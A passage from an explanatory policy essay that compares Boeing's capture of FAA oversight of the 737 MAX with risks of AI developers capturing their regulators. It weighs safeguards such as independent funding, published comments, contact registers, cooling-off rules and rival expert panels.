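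The official decision on the manuals fairly clearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Pilots should know about a system that can push the nose down, the decision left them ignorant of it, and Boeing had reason to avoid costly extra training. Investigators could show the company's part because they had its internal messages. The wider charge, that aircraft makers had captured the whole system of delegation, is harder to prove. They did lobby for more delegation, but Congress also wanted faster approvals, and the FAA had too few specialists to do all the work itself. American airlines had also been extremely safe for the previous decade, so delegation seemed to be working.

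Like Boeing, AI developers know far more than the officials who oversee them, decide much of what those officials see, and lose money when a launch is late. The late change to MCAS is especially relevant because the model that AISI tests before launch may differ from the one on sale, as OpenAI said of GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's protections became stricter, but a developer could also make a model more dangerous after the test, and AISI would need some way to find out.

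But the two cases differ in legal power. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, and it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. CAISI has no such power to delegate, so American oversight of AI is weaker in this respect than the system that failed at Boeing. Aviation also has detailed safety standards and investigators who can usually establish why an aircraft crashed, while experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe.

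Rival AI companies check each other's products, which is one advantage AI has over aviation, where Boeing had no large American competitor. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 safeguards, although Amazon is also one of Anthropic's partners.

The Boeing case also involved deception, which is easier to condemn than ordinary capture. A developer could capture an agency without telling it anything false, by choosing which facts to share.

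### Which safeguards would help

Independent funding would help most with auditors and academics. Public money or a pooled fund would give auditors less reason to please the developers that hire them. University laboratories that rely on a company's computers have a reason to study questions the company likes, and independent funding would free them from that reliance. Funding alone would not give anyone access to unreleased models.

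Published findings let people check whether a policy fits the evidence behind it. Publishing what companies tell officials matters as much. Tran and colleagues could do their study because most agencies post online the comments they receive. If the White House had posted the comments on its testing framework, even a year late, outsiders could see what each developer asked for and which requests officials accepted.

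**Contact registers** record meetings between officials and lobbyists. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. That is a striking imbalance, but the records don't show what anyone asked for. Another expert thought disclosing meetings with lobbyists would be only slightly effective, and a third described dinners that stretched the limits on gifts as far as possible. A register would be much more useful if it included a one-page summary of each request.

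Cooling-off periods stop officials from taking jobs with companies they have recently overseen. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but AI has few experts, and most of them have worked for developers or may want to. A two-year ban on joining any developer could leave a testing institute with nobody to hire. It would be better to ban former officials from working on matters they handled in government, and to make new recruits sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their old employer. The rules also need competent enforcement, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to judge which jobs create a conflict of interest.

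**Rival expert advice** is probably the best protection against an official hearing only one side. It has to come early, because the first draft of a law determines most of what people later argue about. Competing developers can provide some of it, but they share an interest in cheap audits and weak penalties, so officials also need academics, consumer groups and specialists of their own. Consultation takes time, which is a serious drawback when new models appear every few weeks. A standing panel of outside experts with security clearances could give officials a second opinion within days. Such a panel might have told Lutnick in June whether Amazon's discovery justified a halt.

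Many of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that any specific measure could stop officials from gradually adopting an industry's outlook. Hiring people from varied backgrounds may help a little. Regular contact with informed critics may also help a little, because an official who hears only from developers may not realise that knowledgeable people disagree with them.
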